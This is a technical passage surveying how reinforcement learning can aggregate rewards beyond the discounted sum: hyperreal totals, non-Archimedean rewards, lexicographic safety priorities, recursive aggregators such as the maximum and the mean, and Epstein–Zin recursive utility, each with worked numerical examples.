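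If preferences satisfy the first four axioms, a sum of rewards can always express them once the state includes enough memory. The state could contain the entire history, and each reward could be the latest increase in utility. The reward hypothesis is then true but uninformative, because no two situations are ever the same and what the agent learns in one may not apply to another. The hypothesis has practical content only when a small addition to the state is enough, such as a running total or one number per goal.

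## Totals that are not real numbers

The plain sum gives all four streams the value +∞, so it cannot rank them. One remedy is to add the rewards in a number system with many infinite numbers. There, a reward of 2 forever can be worth twice as much as a reward of 1 forever, and an extra reward of 1 can still add 1 to the total. This does not contradict the proof that no real-valued function satisfies both finite anonymity and Pareto sensitivity, because these values are not real numbers.

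### Building a total from running totals

Ord uses the hyperreals, which mathematicians developed in the 1960s to make calculus with infinitely small quantities rigorous. A hyperreal is a sequence of real numbers treated as a single number. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … stands for 5, and 1, 2, 3, … stands for an infinite number called ω. The sequence 1, ½, ⅓, … stands for 1/ω, which is greater than 0 but less than every positive real number. Arithmetic works term by term, so ω + ω is 2, 4, 6, …, or 2ω.

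Two sequences stand for the same number if they agree on a "large" set of positions. Sequences that agree from some point on should count as equal, so a set that misses only finitely many positions must be large. That does not settle whether 1, 0, 1, 0, … equals 1 or 0. Someone has to decide whether the odd positions or the even positions are large. A free ultrafilter makes all such decisions at once, subject to these rules:

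- Every set that misses only finitely many positions is large.
- Of any set and its complement, exactly one is large.
- Any set that contains a large set is large, and the overlap of two large sets is large.

The axiom of choice guarantees that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can specify one.

The value of a stream is its sequence of running totals, read as one hyperreal. In effect, the agent adds up the first ω rewards:

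| Stream | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 11, 12, 13, … | ω + 9 |
| B | 0, 2, 4, 6, … | 2ω − 2 |
| C | 3, 3, 5, 7, … | 2ω − 1 |
| D | 2, 3, 5, 7, … | 2ω − 1 |

The running totals of C and D differ only at the first position, so they stand for the same number. In each value, the coefficient of ω is the gain and the constant term is the bias.

Overtaking ranks the four streams in the same way, but these values can also be subtracted and averaged. C is better than B by 1 and better than A by ω − 10. An even chance of A or B is worth 1.5ω + 3.5. A one-in-a-million chance of 2 for ever, and otherwise nothing, is worth 0.000002ω, while a certain 2 for ever is worth 2ω. A coin toss between 1 for ever and −1 for ever is worth 0, whereas the plain sum gave ∞ − ∞.

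Some infinite totals are smaller than every positive real multiple of ω. If an agent receives 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16, … and 0 at all others, its total is √ω, rounded down. This is less than 0.001ω, the value of receiving 0.001 at every step.

### When the total depends on the ultrafilter

Overtaking could not rank the oscillating pair $x$ = 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … and $y$ = 0, 2, 0, 2, …. If the odd positions are large, $x$ is worth ω and $y$ is worth ω − 1. If the even positions are large, the values are swapped, so an arbitrary choice decides which stream is better.

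Ord considers leaving such totals undefined, or picking one ultrafilter and accepting its results. He prefers to call a claim determinate if it holds for every ultrafilter. By this standard, it is determinate that $x$ and $y$ differ by 1, and that $x$ would be better if one of its rewards rose by 2, but indeterminate which is better as they stand.

$x$ is better under every free ultrafilter exactly when it is better by the overtaking criterion. If $x$'s running total is higher from some step on, it is higher at all but finitely many steps, and the set of those steps is large under every free ultrafilter. Otherwise, $x$ fails to be ahead at infinitely many steps. The set of those steps is large under some free ultrafilter, so $x$ is not better under that ultrafilter.

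The match holds even when one action's lead over the other shrinks to zero. In the earlier example of an agent that only wants to reach a target, action $a$ has the total $1-0.7^{\omega}$ and action $b$ has $1-0.5\times0.75^{\,\omega-1}$, so $a$ is better by an infinitely small amount. Ord allows rounding finite totals to the nearest real number, which makes the two actions tie.

Ord answers the objection that hyperreals only restate facts about how running totals grow. He points out that mathematicians could likewise replace π with statements about sequences of fractions, but that this would be very inconvenient. The comparison is fair for the four streams, whose values follow from simple formulas. It is less fair for $x$, whose value, unlike π's, depends on a choice that nobody can specify.

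Ord also suggests averaging over ultrafilters, giving odd and even positions equal weight. Both $x$ and $y$ would then be worth ω − ½, which agrees with average overtaking. The series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … would be worth ¼, the value that several established summation methods give it. However, he has no general definition of such an average.

### Inserted zeros and the choice of ω

As with overtaking, a delay makes a stream worse. Putting a zero in front of 1, 1, 1, … lowers the total by 1, and putting one in front of 1, 2, 3, … lowers it by ω. Ord replies that Pareto sensitivity makes this unavoidable. That is sound for a single delay, but repeated delays can remove almost all of a stream's value. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilization with finite energy could have infinitely many years of experience by hibernating for exponentially longer periods between active ones.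 Ord puts the value of such a future at around log ω, far below the ω of a civilization that never hibernates.

The inhabitants might object that they have just as many waking years. If they count only those years, their stream is 1, 1, 1, … and sums to ω. The same question arises for a machine that its owner switches off between tasks, and the hyperreal sum does not determine whether the time it spends switched off should count.

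There is also no special reason to stop at ω, since ω/2 lies beyond every finite step too. Ord suggests that ω could simply serve as the unit for infinite quantities, much as a platinum rod once defined the metre.

A more serious limitation appears when rewards are infinite. The stream 1, 3, 5, … has running totals 1, 4, 9, …, so it is worth ω². A stream that gives a reward of ω at every step should also be worth ω × ω = ω², even though it is better than the first stream at every step. Ord leaves this conflict unresolved.

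### The Archimedean trap

Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that some tasks need such rewards. Real numbers have the Archimedean property: adding any positive number to itself enough times gives a total larger than any other given number. Alexander generalizes this to things that cannot be added. Fix a positive number $r$, and call $x$ significantly less than $y$ if $x\le y-r$. If each number in an endless sequence is significantly less than the next, the sequence rises by at least $r$ each time and eventually exceeds any given real number.

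Other structures need not behave this way. Algorithms whose running times grow like $n$, $n^2$, $n^3$, … are each significantly slower than the one before, but all are faster than an algorithm whose running time grows like $2^n$. Similarly, a robotic surgeon might have an endless list of possible mistakes, each significantly worse than the last, yet all significantly better than killing the patient.

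Alexander proves that real numbers cannot measure such a structure accurately. By "accurately" he means that, for some fixed $r$, one item is significantly less than another exactly when its number is at least $r$ lower. If the surgeon's mistakes score −1, −2, −3, …, no real number is low enough for the patient's death. If they score −½, −¾, −⅞, …, death can score −2, but the scores of successive mistakes eventually differ by less than $r$.

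Replacing an infinite reward or penalty with a very large finite one can change which action is best. Alexander shows this with an example of two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th, … press and nothing on the others. Suppose the designer replaces the infinite reward with 1,000,000. After press 1,048,576, the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and the red button would give more in that time. The agent therefore switches to red, although an infinite reward would have been worth any finite wait.

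### Does the trap rule out real-valued rewards?

The theorem is too weak to support Alexander's conclusion that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence. Alexander reasons that a generally intelligent machine should at least be able to attempt tasks like these.

Real-number scores can rank every mistake correctly and above death, as −½, −¾, −⅞, … do, but the gap between scores cannot stay fixed. Whether such scores describe the surgeon's preferences correctly depends on the risks it would take. They can if, for any two mistakes, it would accept some small enough chance of death to get the milder one instead of the worse one. Real numbers fail only if, for some pair of mistakes, it would refuse every such chance, however small.

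An agent can also attempt a task without receiving the task's own values as rewards. One of Alexander's tasks is to write ever stronger mathematical theories, whose strength is non-Archimedean. A mathematician can work on this for an ordinary salary, and a machine could do so for a reward of 1 per assignment done well. The machine might not pursue strength above everything else, but it would understand and attempt the task.

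In the button example, whether an infinite reward makes the agent choose blue also depends on the aggregation rule. An agent that discounts geometrically keeps pressing blue, because any positive fraction of an infinite reward is infinite. An agent that compares long-run averages, starting with the infinite part, prefers red. The infinite rewards become so rare that they average 0 per step, so the buttons tie on the infinite part and red wins on the finite part by 1 to 0.

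Alexander considers letting the finite substitute grow, so that press $2^j$ pays $1{,}000{,}000\times2^j$, but objects that the designer would then be building the correct behaviour into the rewards. Even this fails under discounting. At $\gamma=0.99$, the agent switches to the red button after press 2,048, because the next blue reward, over 4 billion, has a present value of only about 5, while the red button is worth 100.

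As alternatives, Alexander suggests learning from comparisons instead of numerical rewards, or using other number systems. Formal Laurent series are the most practical of these systems. Agents compare them coefficient by coefficient, like the expansions in powers of $1-\gamma$ that led to Blackwell optimality. But he proves that they still cannot represent some structures, including the strength of theories. He rejects hyperreal rewards for practical use because they depend on an ultrafilter. He prefers the surreal numbers, a larger system that needs no ultrafilter, though he hesitates to call them practical.

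### Values with strict priorities

A simpler approach uses a short list of real numbers in order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives such values by dropping continuity from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, building on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner. If preferences satisfy the other three axioms (completeness, transitivity and independence), the agent still maximizes expected utility, but each utility is a vector. The agent compares vectors lexicographically, so the first entry where they differ determines which ranks higher. Ranking policies by gain and then by bias is one such comparison.

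To apply this to sequences of events, Shakerinava and colleagues add the earlier axiom that putting the same event in front of two lotteries does not change which is better, with an exception for events that end the task. The value then has the form

$$u(e\cdot\tau)=r(e)+\Gamma(e)\,u(\tau)$$

where $e$ is the first event, $\tau$ is the rest of the sequence and $r(e)$ is a vector of rewards. The matrix $\Gamma(e)$ takes the place of the discount factor. Its entries are positive on the diagonal and zero above it, so a higher priority can affect a lower one but never the reverse. For an event that ends the task, the whole matrix is zero.

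These axioms do not determine how many priorities there are. For safety problems, Shakerinava and colleagues therefore add an axiom called Safety First. It requires one outcome to be so bad that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every safe lottery. Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes. Two numbers are then enough. The unsafe outcome is worth $(-1,0)$, and a safe outcome is worth $(0,v)$, where $v$ is its ordinary utility. In a lottery, the first number is minus the probability of disaster. For an event that neither ends the task nor causes a disaster,

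$$u(e\cdot\tau)=\big(u_1(\tau),\ (1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big)$$

The factor $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe, so a disaster cancels the rewards that came before it.

No single real number can replace the pair in general, for the same reason as in Basu and Mitra's proof. Each probability of disaster would need its own interval of values, and the real line cannot contain that many disjoint intervals.

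The main results about optimal policies still hold without continuity. In a finite lexicographic MDP, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, and the agent finds it by choosing the lexicographically best action in each state. The proof assumes that every diagonal entry of $\Gamma$ is below 1. Under Safety First the upper-left entry is 1, so the theorem does not directly cover endless Safety First tasks. It looks possible to close this gap, because in a finite MDP an agent that always takes a safest action achieves the highest possible probability of safety.

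Constrained MDPs, which maximize one reward subject to a limit on another, lack these properties. In the earlier taxi example, the fast route earns 10 and uses 2 units of energy, and the slow route earns 6 and uses 1. If the taxi may use at most 1.5 units on average, the best policy is to choose each route half the time, which earns an average of 8. An optimal stationary policy may also depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, which holds for strict priorities but not for constraints.

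### Any risk outweighs every gain

Suppose a delivery robot can stay in its depot, at no risk and for no reward, or make a three-step trip that pays 4 per step. The last step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a pedestrian, which is the unsafe outcome. Without discounting, the values from the end backward are:

- last step: 0.999 × (0, 4) + 0.001 × (−1, 0) = (−0.001, 3.996)
- last two steps: (−0.001, 0.999 × 4 + 3.996) = (−0.001, 7.992)
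- whole trip: (−0.001, 11.988)

Staying in the depot is worth (0, 0), so the robot stays. It would also stay if the reward per step were 4 billion, or if the risk were one in a trillion. If the death had a finite penalty, the robot would make the trip whenever that penalty was below 11,988.

Many people would endorse the robot's caution if the risk of killing someone were 1 in 1,000, but few would if it were 1 in a trillion, since they accept larger risks whenever they order a parcel. The depot probably isn't perfectly safe either. If a fire there is slightly more likely to kill someone than the trip is, the robot must go out, even if the trip loses money. Real risks are almost never exactly equal, so the second number would hardly ever matter.

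Strict priorities are more reasonable when exact ties are common. For example, a robot in a known maze may have many routes that are certain to reach the exit, and can then choose the fastest of them. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives that cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

Hyperreal totals cause the reverse problem. Any positive real probability of an infinite gain, however small, outweighs every finite gain, which Ord calls fanaticism. He suspects the answer is that there are limits to what morality can demand, so a person may sometimes choose the worse option. This is little help with a machine that always maximizes its total, unless its designer also allows it to choose the worse option sometimes.

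In a finite discounted MDP, a designer can avoid vector-valued totals by giving the first priority a large enough finite weight. There are only finitely many stationary deterministic policies, so the smallest nonzero difference between them in the first priority is positive, and a large enough weight makes that difference exceed every difference in the second. But if two policies differ in the first priority only by a disaster that happens when a fair coin lands heads thirty times in a row, the weight must be about a billion times the range of ordinary rewards. An error of 0.001 in the estimated risk then shifts the total by about a million times that range.

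### Learning from noisy estimates

Estimation noise causes a particular problem for vectors compared by strict priority. An agent with a single reward loses little by confusing two nearly equal actions. With strict priorities, two actions can be equal on the first priority and far apart on the second. The agent's estimates of the first priority are almost never exactly equal, so noise determines its choice and the second priority has no influence.

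*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) handles this much as HOPE did for gain and bias, by treating actions as tied on one priority if they are within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best. Its version of Q-learning keeps one table of values per priority, so having two priorities only doubles the number of values to store and update.

The tolerance $\tau$ is harder to set because the convergence theorem requires it to be positive but smaller than the gap between any two actions' true values, which the designer does not know in advance. Read literally, this condition excludes exact ties, but lower priorities matter only when actions tie, so it presumably refers to nonzero gaps. For any other tolerance, Skalse and colleagues prove that the eventual loss on the first priority is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. At $\tau=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this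 bound is 1, so the first priority is no longer strict.

They also tested neural-network versions against methods for constrained problems, with ten runs per environment. In a grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moved in a random direction 10% of the time, the lexicographic version of deep Q-learning was the safest method but never earned any reward. Two lexicographic policy-gradient methods were about as safe as some of the constrained ones and earned the most reward. In a traffic simulation, every method caused about as many collisions as random driving but learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but it is a worrying result for a car whose first priority is to avoid collisions, because the agent pursued its second priority while failing at its first.

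Designers can soften the first priority by asking only for a sufficient level of it. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the Bellman optimality equation then fails, so methods based on Q-learning lose their guarantees. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, show what this means in a small problem. A spaceship makes an outward and a return journey, and must succeed at least 88% of the time while taking as little time as possible. On each leg it can take a slow route that never fails, a direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or an instant teleport that succeeds 85% of the time. They trained an agent 20 times for 20,000 episodes each, and then repeated this with a learning rate that fell to zero, which removes most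 of the noise:

| Outward, return | Success | Mean time | Runs, constant rate | Runs, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, slow | 90% | 14.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Slow, direct | 90% | 19.9 | 13 | 20 |
| Slow, slow | 100% | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| Slow, teleport | 85% | 12 | 2 | 0 |

The first row is the correct answer. Noise explains why the results in the fourth column vary and why two runs ended with a policy that misses the threshold. But without the noise, the agent chose the wrong policy every time. On the return leg, it chooses the direct route because that route is faster and succeeds 90% of the time, which is enough if the risk already taken on the outward leg isn't counted. Two direct legs would succeed only 81% of the time, so the agent has to fly the outward leg slowly, where the slow route adds the most time.

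With a penalty of −1 for failure and the threshold adjusted to match, the agent can carry the outward risk forward. It then found the correct policy in 10 of 20 runs, and in all 20 when the learning rate decreased during training. When Ding and colleagues added one more state, which delayed the penalty by a step, the agent found the correct policy in none of 20 runs.

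## Aggregating by rules other than addition

Some goals depend on the largest or smallest reward rather than on the total or average. The largest matters in a search for new drugs, which succeeds if it finds one excellent molecule, however many useless ones it tries. The smallest matters in a communication network, where the slowest link on a route limits the flow.

The discounted sum is recursive, since a stream's value is its first reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the rest. A recursive aggregator keeps this structure but replaces the addition with another function of the first reward and a summary of the rest.

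### Building the summary from the end

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, define such rules for finite lists of rewards. A rule has three parts:

1. The **initial value** is the summary of an empty list.
2. The **update function**, written $\triangleright$, takes a reward and the summary of everything after it, and returns the summary of the longer list.
3. The **read-out** turns the finished summary into a single number.

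The summary may have to hold several numbers. For example, the mean of the later rewards is not enough to compute the new mean when an earlier reward is added. If the later rewards average 4 and a reward of 1 comes before them, the new mean is 2.5 if there was one later reward and 3.25 if there were three. A summary that holds a count and a sum is enough. For the rewards 4, 1, 7, it starts at (0, 0) and, working back from the last reward, becomes (1, 7), (2, 8) and (3, 12), and the read-out is 12/3 = 4.

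| Rule | Summary | Initial value | After adding reward r in front | Read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | s | 0 | r + γs | s |
| Maximum | m | −∞ | max(r, m) | m |
| Minimum | n | +∞ | min(r, n) | n |
| Discounted maximum | m | −∞ | max(r, γm) | m |
| Mean | count k, sum s | 0, 0 | k + 1, s + r | s/k |
| Range | m, n | −∞, +∞ | max(r, m), min(r, n) | m − n |

The variance can be computed from three numbers: the count, the sum and the sum of squares. No summary of fixed size is enough to compute the median exactly.

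If nothing is random, a policy leads from each state $s$ to one next state $s'$ with one reward $r(s)$. Tang and colleagues show that the summary $\tau$ of the rewards from $s$ onwards then satisfies a generalized Bellman equation:

$$\tau(s)=r(s)\triangleright\tau(s')$$

At a final state, $\tau$ is the initial value. With $r\triangleright s=r+\gamma s$, this is the ordinary Bellman equation for a fixed policy. The agent chooses the action that leads to the best updated summary.

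### Order sensitivity and the four streams

A rule is order-sensitive if swapping two rewards can change a stream's value. The discounted sum is order-sensitive, since 1, 0, 0, … is worth 1 and 0, 1, 0, … is worth $\gamma$. The maximum, minimum, mean and range are not, even though they all process rewards one at a time.

For an endless stream, the maximum may have to be a supremum, the smallest number that no reward exceeds. The rewards ½, ⅔, ¾, … never reach 1, but their supremum is 1. Each of the four streams does reach its highest and lowest reward:

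| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 10 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Discounted maximum, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 3 | 2 |
| Range | 9 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The maximum ranks A first and C second, and ties B with D. A would still come first if every reward after the 10 were −1,000. The minimum puts A and D ahead because they never go a step without a reward. An agent that wants the smallest possible range picks D. The discounted maximum also ranks D above B, because D's first reward of 2 comes a step earlier.

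Rearranging the dates, even infinitely many of them, never changes the maximum, so the maximum satisfies full anonymity. It must therefore violate Pareto sensitivity. For example, C has the same maximum as 3, 3, 3, …, even though the latter gives more at every step after the first.

Discounting can also make these rules useless. If rewards are bounded and never negative, the terms $\gamma^t r_t$ shrink to 0, so the discounted minimum of every endless stream is 0. The discounted maximum is likewise always 0 when all rewards are negative. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, therefore assume nonnegative rewards, and note that any bounded rewards can be made to meet this condition. Adding a constant to every reward achieves this but can change the ranking. At $\gamma=0.9$, the stream 0, 1.2, 0, 0, … has a discounted maximum of 1.08 and beats 1, 0, 0, 0, …, which has a discounted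 maximum of 1. After adding 10 to every reward, the first stream is worth 10.08 and the second 11. In endless tasks, adding a constant doesn't change the ranking by discounted sum, because it raises every stream's value by the same amount.

### When the recursion has one solution

An endless stream has no last reward, so there is no point at which the initial value enters the calculation. The recursion alone has to determine the value. Tang and colleagues give a sufficient condition for it to have at most one solution. For some constant $k<1$, every reward $r$ and all summaries $a$ and $b$, the update must satisfy

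$$d(r\triangleright a,\ r\triangleright b)\le k\,d(a,b)$$

where $d$ measures the distance between summaries and is 0 only if they are identical. This is the contraction argument for discounting in a more general form. If the summaries are real numbers and the rewards are bounded, the condition also guarantees that a solution exists.

The discounted maximum meets the condition with $k=\gamma$. The distance between $\gamma a$ and $\gamma b$ is $\gamma$ times the distance between $a$ and $b$, and raising any number below $r$ to $r$ cannot move them farther apart.

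Without discounting, the equation for the maximum reward can have many solutions. If a state pays 1 and leads back to itself, its equation is $V=\max(1,V)$, which holds for every $V \geq 1$. A learner that starts with a guess of 5 therefore keeps it forever, although the correct value is 1. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, the guess falls to 4.5, then 4.05, and reaches 1 after 16 rounds. Starting from −∞ fixes the problem without discounting, because the guess after $n$ rounds is then the best of the first $n$ rewards.

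That remedy gives the right value but does not solve the delay problem. As with the undiscounted sum, an agent that can collect a single reward at any time may put it off forever.

The mean fails for another reason, which is that its summary includes a count $k$ that would have to satisfy $k=k+1$, which no finite number can do. The long-run average therefore needs its own equations, with a gain and a bias.

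### Planning one step at a time

Even where every policy has a unique value, an agent may be unable to plan backward. Suppose an agent wants the highest mean reward. It receives 0 and then reaches a fork, where it can take 4 and stop or take 3, 3, 3 and stop. At the start it plans to take the three 3s, which give a mean of 2.25 against 2 for the 4. At the fork it no longer counts the 0, so it switches to the 4, which now has a mean of 4 against 3.

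Tang and colleagues' optimality equation assumes that some policy is best from every state, but no such policy exists here. An algorithm that picks the highest mean at the fork and works backward ends up with 2.

Backward planning works if the update is order-preserving, meaning that if summary $a$ is at least as good as $b$, then $r\triangleright a$ is at least as good as $r\triangleright b$. Addition, the maximum and the minimum are order-preserving, with or without discounting, but the mean and the range are not. The property resembles Koopmans's stationarity, although the maximum satisfies only a weak version. Under the maximum, 2, 2, 2, … is better than 1, 1, 1, …, but putting a 10 in front of both makes them tie.

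Cui and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*, replace the addition in the Bellman update with a general operation and give sufficient conditions for the updates to converge to an optimal policy. Their main example is the bottleneck objective, the smallest reward along the way. Suppose a message can go through relay $x$, over links of capacity 5 and then 6, or through relay $y$, over links of capacity 8 and then 3. The routes carry min(5, 6) = 5 and min(8, 3) = 3, so the message should go through $x$.

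Cui and Yu tried the method on two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and the Atari game Breakout. It performed competitively on both, using different strategies from the usual solutions. They also applied it to finding the route with the greatest flow through a network and to routing in a wireless network. An earlier method for the wireless problem estimated values from complete runs. The modified Bellman update can use each step as it happens, so it learned noticeably faster and more stably.

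An older framework explains what these cases have in common. Perny, Spanjaard and Weng (2005), in *Algebraic Markov Decision Processes*, take rewards from a semiring, a set with two operations of which one distributes over the other. In the ordinary case, addition combines the rewards along a path and the maximum chooses between paths. In the bottleneck case, the minimum does the combining. Distributivity means that

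$$\min(r,\max(a,b))=\max(\min(r,a),\min(r,b))$$

On the left side, the agent chooses the better continuation and then adds the link $r$, while on the right side it adds the link to both continuations before choosing. Since the results agree, the agent can discard the worse continuation early. This makes backward planning possible, and Perny and colleagues use it to solve algebraic Bellman equations over a finite horizon.

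### Chance and the running maximum

Suppose an agent's best reward so far is 3, and its last reward will be 0 or 4 with equal probability. Its final maximum will be 3 or 4, so the expected maximum is 3.5. But the expected last reward is 2, and the maximum of 3 and 2 is 3. Taking the expectation first leaves out the possible gain from 3 to 4. With addition the order makes no difference, because 3 + 2 is 5, and the average of 3 + 0 and 3 + 4 is also 5.

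Veviurko and colleagues report that a 2006 learning rule for the maximum made this exchange. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) corrected the error, proved that the resulting Q-learning algorithm converges, and used the method to design drug molecules. However, its recursion still takes an expectation at each step before comparing the result with the preceding reward, so its values can fall below the true expected maximum in random environments.

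This can lead to the wrong choice. In an example by Veviurko and colleagues, without discounting, an agent first receives 6 and then chooses between a gamble that pays 12 or 0 and a safer one that pays 9 or 7, all with even chances:

| | Gamble on 12 or 0 | Gamble on 9 or 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum from the start | ½ × 12 + ½ × 6 = 9 | ½ × 9 + ½ × 7 = 8 |
| Maximum of 6 and the expected second reward | max(6, 6) = 6 | max(6, 8) = 8 |
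| Expected maximum from the second step alone | 6 | 8 |

The first gamble is better for an agent planning from the start, but the second is better for an agent that reaches the same choice with no earlier rewards. The right action depends on the best reward so far, $y$, which the ordinary state does not include. The first gamble is better when $y$ is between 4 and 12. When $y$ is 12 or more, neither gamble can exceed it, so they tie.

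Veviurko and colleagues therefore add $y$ to the state. They define $\hat v(s,y)$ as the expected value of the larger of $y$ and the discounted maximum from $s$ onwards. After a reward $r$, the record becomes $y'=\max(r,y)/\gamma$, and a fixed policy satisfies

$$\hat v(s,y)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(y',\hat v(s',y'))\big]$$

Discounting at the next state starts one step later, so the old maximum must be divided by $\gamma$ at each step to stay comparable. At $\gamma=0.9$, a maximum of 10 becomes 28.7 after ten steps, and a new reward then changes the maximum only if it exceeds 28.7. The value update is a contraction with factor $\gamma$, and so is the version that chooses actions.

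With $y$ in the state, the agent has no reason to abandon its plan, but the plan can be strange. Once the agent has picked A and received 10, it is indifferent to any later reward of 10 or less. In an endless task, that may be almost every reward it receives.

Tang and colleagues instead carry the whole probability distribution of the summary backward. In the example, the first gamble leaves a distribution of 12 or 0, and putting the 6 in front turns this into 12 or 6, with the correct mean of 9. This works for evaluating a fixed policy, but choosing between the gambles still requires knowing what came before. Tang and colleagues leave the convergence of such methods in random environments to future work. In their experiments with random policies, they aggregate expected rewards instead, and argue that this is a meaningful goal in itself.

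The conflict with chance arises only with probability-weighted averages. In the first example, both orders give 3 if the agent values uncertain steps by their worst possible outcome, and 4 if it values them by their best. Perny and colleagues allow for such alternatives by measuring uncertainty in a second semiring, which can represent degrees of possibility as well as probabilities.

### Experiments with the maximum

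A maximum can make a distant goal easier to learn. Veviurko and colleagues built a chain of five states in which reaching the last state gives a reward of 1 and reaching a middle state gives a smaller reward. During training they randomly skipped up to 90% of the updates for transitions into the last state. When they skipped many of these updates, learning with the maximum found the best policy significantly faster than learning with the discounted sum. They attribute this to the learning target for the last state, which is 1 from the beginning with the maximum, while the sum's target includes the estimated value of staying there, which keeps changing.

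They then compared the two objectives in simulated mazes, where an agent steers a ball to a goal within 1,000 steps. They adapted two popular algorithms, PPO and TD3, to optimize the maximum reward. Some reward functions gave the agent a reward for reaching cells closer to the goal, either at every cell or only at every second, third or fourth. The adapted versions succeeded at all four spacings, while the standard versions tended to learn worse policies when the rewarded cells were far apart. Staying in a rewarded cell can produce a high total reward, but it doesn't raise the maximum.

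Veviurko and colleagues tuned the shape of this reward on the standard algorithms, so the comparison was not biased against them. In a maze where some actions were replaced by random ones, the new version of TD3 also succeeded, while the version based on the older recursion was highly inconsistent. The new version also learned two tasks in which a robot arm pushes or slides a puck to a target, and standard TD3 failed on both. Each of these tasks has a single goal to reach, and using a maximum should help most in tasks of this kind.

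Tang and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including three simulated machines with four random seeds each. They used TD3 with several aggregation rules:

| Rule | Lunar lander | One-legged hopper | Four-legged ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Lands smoothly | Performs well on most measures | Moves steadily |
| Discounted maximum | Thrusts hard and risks crashing | Soon loses its balance | Runs too fast and rolls over |
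| Minimum | Descends cautiously | Applies no force and falls | Stays low and collapses |
| Discounted sum minus variance | Stays in the air | Moves steadily for slightly less reward | Stays up longer for less reward |

The hopper's lowest reward usually comes from the penalty for using its joints, so an agent that maximizes its lowest reward does nothing. The designers of these tasks chose rewards that make sense when added up. Changing the aggregation rule while keeping the rewards changes the goal to one that may be poor.

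In the last experiment, the goal itself was an unusual rule, the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's mean return by the standard deviation of its returns. Agents allocated money among 11 sector indices of the American stock market, using data from 2006 to 2021. They trained on five years at a time and were tested on a later year. The first baseline used rewards that approximate changes in the Sharpe ratio. The second came from *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which converts objectives like this one into sums.

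| Method | Test Sharpe ratio, mean ± standard deviation over five seeds |
|---|---|
| Approximate Sharpe rewards | 0.29 ± 1.22 |
| Conversion into a sum | 0.48 ± 0.79 |
| Recursive aggregation | 1.12 ± 0.92 |

The new method has the highest mean and was best or close to best in 8 of 10 test years. But its lead of 0.64 over the second-best method is smaller than either method's standard deviation, so with five seeds there is considerable doubt that it is really better. The Sharpe ratio is also not order-preserving, so backward planning is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

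### Rewriting the maximum as a sum

The conversion in *Tackling Decision Processes* works by paying the agent for each change in the objective. For the maximum, the enlarged state includes the highest reward so far, $h$, and the agent receives

$$\max(0,\ r-h)$$

The rewards 1, 0, 4, 2, 7 become 1, 0, 3, 0, 3, which add up to 7. Because the new sum equals the original maximum on every history, the two are also equal in expectation, so ordinary algorithms and their convergence proofs apply. Like the earlier method, this one rewards each increase in utility, but it tracks only one extra number, the highest reward so far, instead of the whole history. Maximum-reward goals therefore do not refute the reward hypothesis, although they may need that extra number.

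The converted rewards must be added without discounting. At $\gamma=0.9$, the rewards 2, 3 become 2, 1, which have a discounted sum of 2.9, while the discounted maximum of the original rewards is 2.7. Discounting the converted rewards would thus create a third objective.

How much memory a conversion needs depends on the rule. The agent must remember one number for the maximum and three for the Sharpe ratio, but the median may require it to remember almost everything. For a rule such as the mean, the best action can depend on past rewards. If the agent from the earlier example has already received a 0 when it reaches the fork, it should take the 3s; otherwise it should take the 4. Tang and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method leaves the state unchanged, but a policy that sees only the fork cannot make the right choice in both cases.

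### Recursive utility in economics

Economists also use recursions other than addition, mainly to separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. David Kreps and Evan Porteus introduced recursive utility in 1978, and Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed a widely used version in 1989. *Existence and uniqueness of recursive utilities without boundedness* (2020) gives their recursion for a stream of consumption $C_t$. With $\alpha$ for risk aversion, it is

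$$V_t=\Big\{(1-\beta)\,C_t^{1-\rho}+\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_t[V_{t+1}^{1-\alpha}]\big)^{\frac{1-\rho}{1-\alpha}}\Big\}^{\frac{1}{1-\rho}}$$

The recursion first replaces the uncertain future value with a certainty equivalent, the sure value that the agent considers just as good. The certainty equivalent depends on $\alpha$. The recursion then combines it with present consumption, using the discount factor $\beta$ and a parameter $\rho$. The quantity $1/\rho$, called the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, measures how readily the agent trades consumption at one date for consumption at another.

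Suppose $\beta=\rho=½$, consumption now is 4, and the future is worth 1 or 9 with equal probability. At $\alpha=½$, the certainty equivalent of the future is 4 and the whole plan is worth 4. At $\alpha=2$, the certainty equivalent falls to 1.8 and the plan is worth about 2.79. If the future is certain, $\alpha$ has no effect. When $\alpha=\rho$, the recursion reduces to an expected discounted sum of utilities, in which a single function determines attitudes to both risk and variation over time.

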